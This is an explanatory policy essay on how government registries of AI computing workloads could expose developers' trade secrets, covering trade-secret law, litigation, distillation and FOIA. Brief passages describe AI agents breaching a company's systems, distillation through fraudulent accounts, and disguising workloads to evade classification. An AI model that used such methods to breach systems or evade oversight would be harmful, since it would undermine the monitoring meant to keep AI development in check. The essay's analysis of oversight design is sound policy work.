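# Trade Secrets and Government Registries of AI Computing Workloads

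## What a workload registry records and whose secrets it touches

A workload registry is a government record of large computing facilities, their customers, and the jobs, or workloads, that run there. A workload might be training an AI model, serving a finished model to the public, or simulating the weather. Governments are interested in these records because the most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of computing, most of which happens in data centers that hold tens of thousands of specialized chips. Inspectors can find and count chips, unlike the software or ideas that go into a model.

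Parts of the idea have already been law. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), according to Rahman in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). A US export rule of November 19, 2026 targets companies from China and certain other countries that rent controlled chips remotely. It requires hardware suppliers to ask whether a foreign data center has such customers, according to the law firm Jones Day in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Treaty proposals go further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one scheme in which data center operators would log their workloads to show that enough of their chip time went to something other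 than a large training run.

Records like these can give away valuable secrets, and the secrets often belong to someone other than the company that hands the record over.

### The four parties

The customer is the AI developer or other user whose workload runs on the chips. The compute provider owns, houses or rents out those chips. Many developers rent because data centers cost a lot up front and become cheaper per chip as they grow (Heim, Fist et al., *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). The registrar is the government office that receives the reports, together with any contractors it employs. An outsider is anyone who wants to read the reports but has no right to, especially a rival developer or foreign state.

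Suppose a rule requires a cloud company to report that a customer rented 50,000 chips for three months. The filing may contain some of the cloud company's secrets, such as its prices, but a competitor would be most interested in what it reveals about the customer's plans. The cloud company writes the filing and faces the penalty for leaving something out, yet it has less to lose than the customer if those plans become public. It may not know which figures are sensitive, and the customer may never see the filing.

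The provider can also be a competitor. Anthropic, for example, rents from Google, which builds rival models. Google and Meta run much of their AI work in their own buildings, so the company that reports also owns the secrets and has a strong reason to guard them. Heim and colleagues worry that a developer that is its own provider, or has close financial ties to its provider, also has an unusually strong incentive to report falsely. Where capacity passes through a chain of resellers, the November 2026 rule may mean that suppliers and operators have to require information about their customers' customers and how they use the capacity, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

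### Two founding proposals

Two papers developed the case for using compute providers as a source of information. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) began with a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim recommended adapting the "know your customer" rules that require banks to establish who their clients are and who controls them. Providers would run these checks on any customer whose total use of computing approached a threshold, which they suggested setting at about the amount used to train the leading models of the day. Warnings might come at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and a customer that reached it without passing the checks would lose access.

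Egan and Heim argued that this need not endanger secrets, because providers bill by the chip-hour and can calculate a customer's total operations without looking at code or data. They also warned that an AI developer could avoid being reported by splitting its work among providers. After the United States required banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some people split their payments to stay below the line, a practice known as structuring. Catching AI developers who did this would require providers to share information about customers with one another or with the government.

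Executive Order 14110 contained a version of the scheme for foreign customers. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment submitted to the Commerce Department in December 2023, proposed adding a lighter record for everyone below the threshold. Providers would report every six months how much computing they had contracted to each geographic region, and the government would keep commercially sensitive figures confidential.

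Heim, Fist and six co-authors widened the argument in 2024, proposing that providers secure their customers' models, keep records, verify what customers declared and, in some cases, cut off those who broke the rules. Their central technical claim was that providers can determine a workload's type, such as large-scale training or inference (running a finished model to get answers), and its size in operations from information they largely hold already. They based this partly on published research and partly on interviews with six commercial providers, which often collected such information to improve their services. They cautioned that most of the published tests used small, tidy collections of workloads, and that customers could make a job harder to recognize by disguising it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives much the same list of what providers already collect: chip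 types, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth.

Heim and colleagues call this information "non-confidential". That is fair between customer and provider, since the provider already has the readings. It is less fair once the readings are sent to a government office, because more people can then see them and the customer has no contract with that office. Heim and colleagues seem aware of this, as they suggest that providers might keep most records to themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

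### What there is to steal

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a fixed design. Training finds useful values for the weights. The chips take a batch of examples, compute the model's output, measure how far it is from the desired output, adjust every weight slightly to shrink the error, and repeat with the next batch. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and a big run spreads it over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Developers experiment with designs and data before the main run. Afterwards they refine the model on smaller sets of data and put it into service.

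This process involves several kinds of secret, and a registry threatens some more than others. The architecture is the model's design, including the number, size, type and arrangement of its parts. The weights are the product, and whoever copies them has the model without paying to train it. Data selection matters because much of the raw text is public, but how the developer chooses, cleans and mixes it is not. The training recipe includes the run's settings, such as the size of each adjustment, and how the developer divides the work among chips. The schedule and scale of a run include when it began, when it should end and how many chips it uses. A rival can't learn how to build a model from these details, but may learn how much a company is investing and roughly when its next product is due.

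Not everything a company would rather keep quiet counts as a trade secret. US federal law sets out the test in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), and the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, sorts it into three elements:

- The information is actually secret. Other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
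- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

Almost any business or technical information can qualify as a trade secret, including a novel compilation of public facts. A developer may therefore have a trade secret in its selection of training data, even if anyone can read the web pages it chose. Model weights and code also fit the definition easily. Chip counts are less certain. They are business information and may be valuable, but a count that the company has announced to investors is not secret.

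Under the statute, the owner of a trade secret is whoever has rightful title to it or a license in it. A provider that only stores a customer's weights would ordinarily have neither. Owners can complain only of misappropriation, which means acquiring a secret by improper means such as theft, bribery or espionage, or disclosing or using it without consent in breach of a duty. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are not improper means, so a rival who deduces a model's size from lawfully published figures has not misappropriated a secret under this wording.

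### A ladder of disclosure

Which trade secrets a registry puts at risk depends on how much detail it receives. The categories of records below, adapted from Heim and colleagues, range from customer information to code and data.

| Rung | What the registrar receives | What a regulator gains | What the record can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity and billing | A legal entity to check against sanctions lists and hold liable | The customer's choice of supplier, budget and stated purpose |
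| 2 | Chip counts and location | A map of where large training runs are possible | Scale; targets for sabotage or espionage |
| 3 | Total operations and duration | A test against a legal threshold | Scale and schedule; a hint of the model's size |
| 4 | Class of workload | Knowledge of whether the chips trained a model, ran one or did something else | The timing of a training run |
| 5 | Detailed telemetry (the chips' readings about themselves) | A check on false or disguised declarations | Features of the architecture and recipe |
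| 6 | Code, data or weights | Answers about content, such as which data went into a model | Every kind of secret listed above |

The identity fields on rung 1 are mostly ordinary company paperwork. Egan and Heim's list includes proof of incorporation, directors, and the home addresses and identity numbers of the people who ultimately own the firm, so the main worry is personal privacy. Billing data differs because it can reveal how much computing a customer uses. Anyone who knows the customer's total bill and the price per chip-hour can divide the first by the second to estimate chip-hours, which comes close to the information on rung 3. Individually negotiated prices make this estimate less precise but don't prevent it.

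Rung 2 shows that a lower rung is not always safer. A data center's location reveals little about model design, but *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) warns that a list of locations could guide physical attacks and spying. The paper proposes a registry of models, not workloads, and advises against collecting any detailed hardware information. It would instead ask developers for the total capacity of their clusters in operations per second and the name of any cloud provider. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, had required owners of clusters above 10^20 operations per second, with fast enough networking, to report the clusters' locations.

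The figure on rung 3 is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed, the hours of use, and the share of top speed that the job achieves. The provider has to guess that share unless it reads the chips' own counters. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent of top speed. Rented time also covers experiments and false starts, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times that of the training run. A customer whose bills imply 10^26 operations may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter to a half of that. A regulator can use the figure as an upper limit. It also gives a rival a rough but useful clue, because model size, quantity of data and total computing tend to rise together, and a good guess at one narrows the range for the others.

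The number of operations alone does not show whether they came from one giant training run, a hundred small ones, or months of answering users' questions, which is the reason for rung 4. Heim and colleagues expected large-scale training to be recognizable by the number of chips, their steady use, the regular pattern of traffic between them, and the lack of much traffic to the outside world. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists climate simulation and financial modeling among the workloads that power draw alone cannot distinguish from AI training. Researchers are still refining the methods, as in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

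Classifying a workload may require the readings of rung 5, such as how busy each chip's cores and memory are. These readings vary with the model's architecture and training algorithm, so they are informative to a regulator but risky for a customer. Heim and colleagues concede in a footnote that some such metadata could expose details of a customer's data. But the provider can examine the readings itself and send the government only the label "training". The rungs describe what the registry receives, and keeping that much less detailed than what the provider can see gives customers a good deal of protection.

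Some rules cannot be checked using only information from below rung 6. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but a count of chip-hours does not show whether the data was biological. Heim and colleagues reject giving providers direct access to code and data as unacceptable. They look instead to confidential computing, in which protected hardware would confirm one fact about a workload without revealing the rest.

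### Three ways to lose a secret

The first way a registry can expose a secret is lawful publication. Many registries are partly public. McKernon and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which publishes basic facts about approved drugs but withholds proprietary details such as clinical trial data. For AI models, they would let the public check only whether a model is registered. Publication is the most final kind of loss because information that anyone can look up is no longer legally a secret, whoever filed it. Removing names may not help much, because so few customers can afford a frontier training run that a regional total may in effect describe one company.

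The second risk is leaks and theft. A registry gathers in one place information that was previously scattered among providers, and governments have lost larger collections. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which hackers based in China obtained 22.1 million records. That case shows that a determined state can get into a sensitive government database, but not how often registries of commercial information leak. The victim of a theft keeps a legal claim against the thief, though it may be of little use against a foreign intelligence service.

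The third is misuse by people with authorized access, such as an official who passes a filing to a favored domestic company or a contractor who later works for a competitor. Heim and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to exploit whatever access an oversight scheme gives them. They cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens and companies to assist intelligence work, and US surveillance orders in 2022 that covered at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Both examples involve governments using legal powers, so they are better evidence of motive and means than of actual abuse of a registry. Encryption and guards, the usual defenses against theft, do little against someone who holds a valid password. Strict limits on access and use help more, but a customer abroad largely has to trust that they are followed.

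## How AI firms keep architectures, data and methods secret: surveys, markets and lawsuits

AI developers already share secrets with employees, cloud companies and contractors, and they sometimes lose them to hackers or departing staff. A registry would add another place from which secrets could leak. The added harm would depend partly on how well developers keep their secrets today and how long those secrets stay valuable.

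### Why firms prefer secrecy to patents and copyright

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to use an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it, and patent offices generally publish applications after 18 months. These terms suit AI firms poorly because leading developers replace their best models every few months. Software patents are also uncertain in the United States, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable. Some AI firms still patent their work, including Google, which holds a US patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, although its researchers also published the design in 2017.

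Copyright arises automatically and requires no disclosure, but it covers only the way someone expresses an idea. It stops a rival from copying a developer's code, but not from writing new code that does the same thing. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk summarized in @IT's Japanese news report *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

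| Kind of secret | Patent | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Possible for a specific new design, which the patent then makes public | Covers the code but leaves the design free to use |
| Weights | A poor fit, because US patent law does not cover data as such | Disputed, partly because no person chose the numbers |
| Data selection | A poor fit, for the same reason | May cover an original selection, but not the reasoning behind it |
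| Training recipe | Possible for a new technique, though infringement inside a rival's data center is hard to detect | Covers the code but not the technique or settings |
| Schedule and scale | None | None, because these are facts |

Trade-secret law can in principle cover every row, although a court may expect a firm to say exactly what the secret is. In *xAI v. Bonta*, a federal judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too abstract (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

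Firms in other industries preferred secrecy long before modern AI. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reported on a 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey that asked 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing what share of their innovations each kind of protection had effectively protected. For new products, the average was 51 percent for secrecy, 35 percent for patents and 53 percent for being first to market. For new processes, meaning new ways of making things, the average was again 51 percent for secrecy but only 23 percent for patents. A training recipe is more like a process than a product, since customers receive the model's answers but never see how the developer made it.

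A broader government survey had similar results. In 2008 the National Science Foundation and the Census Bureau sent their Business R&D and Innovation Survey to about 40,000 US companies. Jankowski (2012) reported in *Business Use of Intellectual Property Protection Documented in NSF Survey* that more businesses rated trademarks and trade secrets as important than copyrights or patents. Neither survey asked about AI models, and both recorded managers' opinions, so they are better evidence of what firms prefer than of how well secrecy works.

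### Everyday protections

Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it, so ordinary security also has a legal purpose. Inside the firm, the basic measure is to give people access only to the code and data they need and to log what they open. Developers usually guard weights most closely. When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, for example, it added security measures meant to protect the weights from non-state attackers.

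Model weights are valuable, but the files are large. Those for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for anyone to download, total about 1.56 terabytes, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Copying that much data from machines that can send out only one megabyte per second would take 18 days, which gives someone time to notice. A training recipe may fit on a few slides or in an engineer's head, so limits on data transfer do little to protect it.

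For secrets like that, developers rely more on confidentiality agreements, in which employees promise not to disclose what they learn, usually even after they leave. These agreements can also help show in court that a company protected its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, attached its employment agreements to its complaint for this purpose.

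In cloud contracts, the compute provider also typically agrees not to look at a customer's content except to run the service or comply with the law. A registry is a legal demand, so the second exception would apply to it. Encryption protects stored files and data in transit even from someone who breaks the contract. But ordinary chips must decrypt data before computing with it, so the company that controls the machines could in principle read it then.

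Developers also leave technical details out of their publications. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. At least one leading developer has therefore treated hardware and training compute as sensitive, and these are the figures a registry would collect on rungs 2 and 3 of the ladder in the previous section.

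Companies that release their model weights often keep their training data secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Mozilla campaigns for open models and has no obvious reason to exaggerate this. A developer that publishes its weights also reveals its architecture, since nobody can run the model without knowing its design, so its choice of data may be the most durable secret it has left.

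### What trade-secret law leaves open

Reverse engineering is as lawful as independent discovery, and it can reveal more than a developer expects. Researchers have recovered parts of a model's architecture from physical traces such as power draw. Departing employees are probably a bigger risk to secrecy. An engineer who has spent two years learning which approaches fail still knows this after changing jobs, and the law usually lets employees take their general skill and experience with them. California, where many AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar people from working for a competitor.

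In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had obtained source code and other secrets through former xAI employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not shown any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Sarah Tishler, a litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, took the ruling to mean that hiring from a competitor is different from stealing its secrets. On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed an amended version with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the claim again, as reported in Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

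By then the case had narrowed to Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had worked on training xAI's Grok 4 model and gave a presentation while interviewing at OpenAI. xAI argued that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets by recruiting him for his knowledge of Grok 4 and asking him to present a past project. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, Judge Lin answered that employers routinely ask candidates about earlier work, and that the complaint did not show that OpenAI had asked for xAI's proprietary methods.

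xAI also argued that Li had disclosed secrets in the presentation and that the interviewers should have realized it. By its account, Li's slides covered training recipes, which of them had worked best, and problems xAI had found in training. But xAI had not filed a copy of the slides or alleged that Li displayed them, so Lin could not tell how much detail the interviewers got. The first page carried the word "confidential". Lin pointed out that they might not have seen it, or might have thought it referred to Li's own agreement to keep the recruitment private. They might also have taken the material to be sensitive without being a trade secret. In separate litigation Li had refused to say whether he shared secrets with OpenAI, but even if he had, that would not show what OpenAI knew.

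Lin gave a second, broader reason for rejecting the disclosure claim. Acquiring a secret is one form of misappropriation, and she read "acquiring" to require active conduct. A company that passively received a secret had not acquired it in this sense, even if it knew what it was getting.

If someone inside a registry sent a customer's filing to a rival that had not asked for it, the customer would probably have a claim against the sender under Lin's reading. The customer would have trouble suing the rival, though, without evidence that it had sought or used the filing. Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's interpretation. Lin's order also suggests a simple precaution. She contrasted xAI's case with one in which the biotechnology company Genentech had put its name, "Confidential" and "Internal Only" on the cover of a report. A registrar could require similar labels that name the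 customer whose secret it is, because the provider's name on the form would not identify the customer.

Proving use would also be difficult, because a finished model does not come with a record of the ideas that went into it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* raises the question of how xAI could have shown that a particular stolen file or method shaped OpenAI's models, especially before it had a right to see OpenAI's internal documents. The law gives an owner more help against the person who took the secret. In a separate case against Li, a court granted xAI a temporary restraining order and found that its trade-secret claim was likely to succeed, according to Beck Reed Riden.

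### The theft of Google's chip secrets

Direct evidence of copying can lead to criminal charges, as in the case of Linwei Ding. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems it uses to train AI. Prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. A 2025 indictment put the total at more than 1,000 files, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

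Ding's job gave him legitimate access, so Google's access controls had not failed in the usual sense. According to the original indictment of March 2024, he pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors also said that an intern used Ding's badge at Google to make it look as if Ding was at work while he was promoting his own company in China. That company, Zhisuan, circulated a document about Google's computing platform that said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

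In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft will do so. Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of 10 years and each espionage count 15, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the uploads, that they would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft convictions, although he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

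On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the remaining counts, fined him $25,000 and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. He seemed to view the theft more harshly by then, calling it a "systematic, brazen effort". He thought the standard sentencing range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the conduct was. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

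Ding was an authorized employee, and he copied Google's files for almost a year even though the company had technical defenses, a contract with him and every reason to watch for theft. A government registry would also have authorized employees who could copy its files. It could reduce the risk by recording only chip counts and total operations, because it would then not hold the kind of detailed information Ding took about how Google builds its systems.

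### Two incidents in October 2026

A recent criminal case gives some idea of how AI companies can lose information even without a registry. On October 9, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November.

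In the other incident, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Cathedral's researchers said this took under 12 hours and gave them access to salary records and internal messages, eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its program for outside security researchers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

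Two publicized incidents cannot show how often secrets leak, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about others. But they do show that the information in a registry's filings would be at some risk even without the registry, so a registry should be judged by how much risk it adds. In both cases the company said the weights were safe, and the information at risk was more ordinary business information. A registry's lower rungs also contain business information, which developers may protect less carefully than weights.

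### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a model by using it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. To distill someone else's model, a developer writes many prompts that require a particular skill, such as coding, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The best training material is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

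Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new defenses had cut the amount of data distillers obtained by around 90 to 99 percent. The defenses mostly protect Claude's written reasoning. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts and accused another Chinese company, Z.ai, of trying to distill Claude.

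Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips, so it has an interest in presenting distillation as a major cause of their success. Several leading Chinese labs dispute that explanation. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article about Moonshot's model, argues that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of the model's strength. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that Chinese models could fall nine months behind if the new defenses against distillation work. Such a result might have settled the argument, but the United States has tightened access to chips at the same time, so either change could explain a wider gap.

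The law on distillation is also unclear. RedMonk found that developers tend to object to it as a breach of their terms of service because they are unsure of their copyright. Trade-secret law does not clearly apply either, since developers sell their models' answers to the public and customers may study what they buy. But the federal statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, so a developer could argue that a rival used fake accounts to extract reasoning the developer had tried to hide.

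A company can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without knowing how many chips trained it, when it was trained, or any other fact a workload registry would hold. This makes the registry's share of the total risk look smaller. But the same episode shows that ordinary usage records can reveal a lot about a customer. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and checked the timing against the company's public plans. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It was looking for fraud and had access to the prompts, which a compute provider ordinarily would not have, but much of its evidence came from request metadata.

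### How long a lead lasts

Developers of open-weight models publish their weights for anyone to download. How far these models lag behind the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how long a technical lead lasts. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

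Other estimates vary with the test. Mozilla estimated a gap of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks models could complete, while Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* gave an average of three months on a combined measure of capability. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably closer to the real gap, since developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident.

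Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ even for a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, put DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, level with a closed model from 9.8 months earlier. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* found it about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. All these figures count from public release. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make their true lead longer.

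If leading developers are only a few months ahead, a registry may reveal little that helps their rivals. If Moonshot can match a leading model in about three months without seeing any filings, the size and dates of an old training run are unlikely to help it much. But a rival that matches a model's score has not necessarily learned how the model was made. It may have used a different method and spent more. A developer that can reach the same result with half the chips keeps that advantage until its rivals learn how to do the same, even if they match its benchmark scores sooner.

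The leading firms may also be selling a lead of a few months. Closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Open models handled nearly a third of the text processed there by late 2025, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The periods do not match exactly, but closed models' share of revenue was clearly much larger than their share of use.

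Some of that money pays for things other than a technical lead. Business Standard attributes the preference for closed models largely to sellers handling deployment and management. The revenue figure is more than a year old, and by August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open. The figure supports the view that a short lead is valuable, but it doesn't show how valuable.

How sensitive a record is therefore depends heavily on its age. When a large training run has just begun, the model's commercial lead has not started, and a rival could use a notice of the run to time its own release. The same notice is much less useful a year after the model comes out. The six-monthly totals that Heim and Egan proposed fall in between, because a run from the past six months may belong to a model that is still unreleased. A government could delay publication until after release, but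 a thief or a dishonest official could still get the records from its office in the meantime. Delay would also do less to protect a training recipe or a choice of data, since a developer is likely to reuse much of it in its next model.

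## What the law does with a secret that a government demands

A company can refuse to show its trade secrets to a rival, but usually not to a government that has legal authority to demand them. In the United States, most of the company's protection comes after it hands them over, from laws that limit what officials can do with the information and, in some cases, require the government to pay if it gives a secret away. The leading case on payment is about pesticides.

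### Monsanto's pesticide data

Anyone selling a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and supply data on its effects on health and the environment. The chemical company Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on such data. In 1978 Congress let the EPA consider one company's data when assessing a rival's product, and let the public see much of the health and safety data. Monsanto sued under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court decided the case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, in 1984.

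The Court first asked whether data could be property. Missouri law protected trade secrets, and the Court noted that owners can sell them or put them in a trust, much as they can with land. A trade secret is property because its owner can exclude others from it. The owner loses that property if either the owner or the government discloses the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential.

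The Court then asked whether the government had taken the property. Courts usually weigh three factors, known as the *Penn Central* test after a 1978 case about a New York railway station: the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how far it upsets the owner's reasonable expectations when investing. The Court found the last factor decisive. Monsanto's reasonable expectations depended on what the government had promised when it received each batch of data, and Congress had changed that promise twice.

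| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about confidentiality | No taking |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, which the EPA then could not disclose, or use for a rival without consent | Disclosure or use for a rival could be a taking |
| After September 30, 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for some data, then payment from rivals who relied on it; public access to health and safety data | No taking |

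For the earliest data, Monsanto cited the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to leak business secrets. The Court read the act as a rule for officials, not as a promise to companies. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed and would have protected the early data from public disclosure too. For the latest data, the Court reasoned that Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit it anyway because it wanted permission to sell its products.

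Monsanto could not get the law blocked, because the Court held that an owner who can sue the government for compensation after a taking generally can't stop it. That rule is reasonable for land, but a court would struggle to put a price on a secret that has been published.

### A customer who made no bargain

Monsanto objected to what the EPA would do with its data, not to having to file it. A registry that kept its reports confidential would therefore probably not take any property. A takings problem would arise if the registrar published a report or gave it to a competitor.

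If a registry law explicitly promised confidentiality, its filings would be in the same position as Monsanto's data from 1972 to 1978. Congress could withdraw the promise for future filings, but the government might have to pay if it released filings already made under it, because the promise helps create a right to compensation.

Without a promise, the customer's position is harder to predict. The Court's reasoning about the latest pesticide data relied on a bargain in which Monsanto gave up some secrecy for a registration. An AI developer that rents chips does not file the report and gets nothing from the government in return. Even the compute provider may not have made such a bargain. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special government benefit. Renting out computers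 looks more like selling raisins than selling pesticides, unless Congress creates a licensing system for it.

The government could answer that a customer who rents chips after the rule takes effect knows that the provider will report, and has usually signed a contract that lets the provider comply with legal demands. The customer would then be like Monsanto before 1972, which could hope for secrecy but had not been promised it. I doubt the comparison is complete, because the customer gave its information to a private company under a duty of confidence, while Monsanto gave its early data directly to the government.

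A customer might also lose at the first step, because a court would have to decide who owns the figure for chip-hours purchased. That figure records the provider's sales as well as the customer's plans. The customer's claim to its architecture or training recipe is much clearer.

### Requests from the public

Even if a federal agency kept its registry closed to the public, anyone, including a competitor, could request the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The agency would have to release them unless one of nine exemptions applied. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone outside the government.

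For 45 years, courts generally treated information that companies had to file as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to obtain. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

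Under this test, a developer has a good case for withholding the amount of computing it uses if it never reveals that figure, and a weaker one if it publicizes the size of its new cluster. A written assurance in the registry rule would avoid the question that the Court left open. Since 2016, Congress has also required an agency to foresee harm from releasing information before withholding it, unless another law prohibits the release. Courts disagree about how much of the old harm test this requirement brings back.

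A separate statute protected information that stores submitted to the department. In an earlier round of the same dispute, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held in 2014 that this statute did not cover the food-stamp totals, because the underlying data came from payment processors and not from the stores. A law that protected "information submitted by AI developers" could similarly leave cloud customers unprotected when the cloud company files the report.

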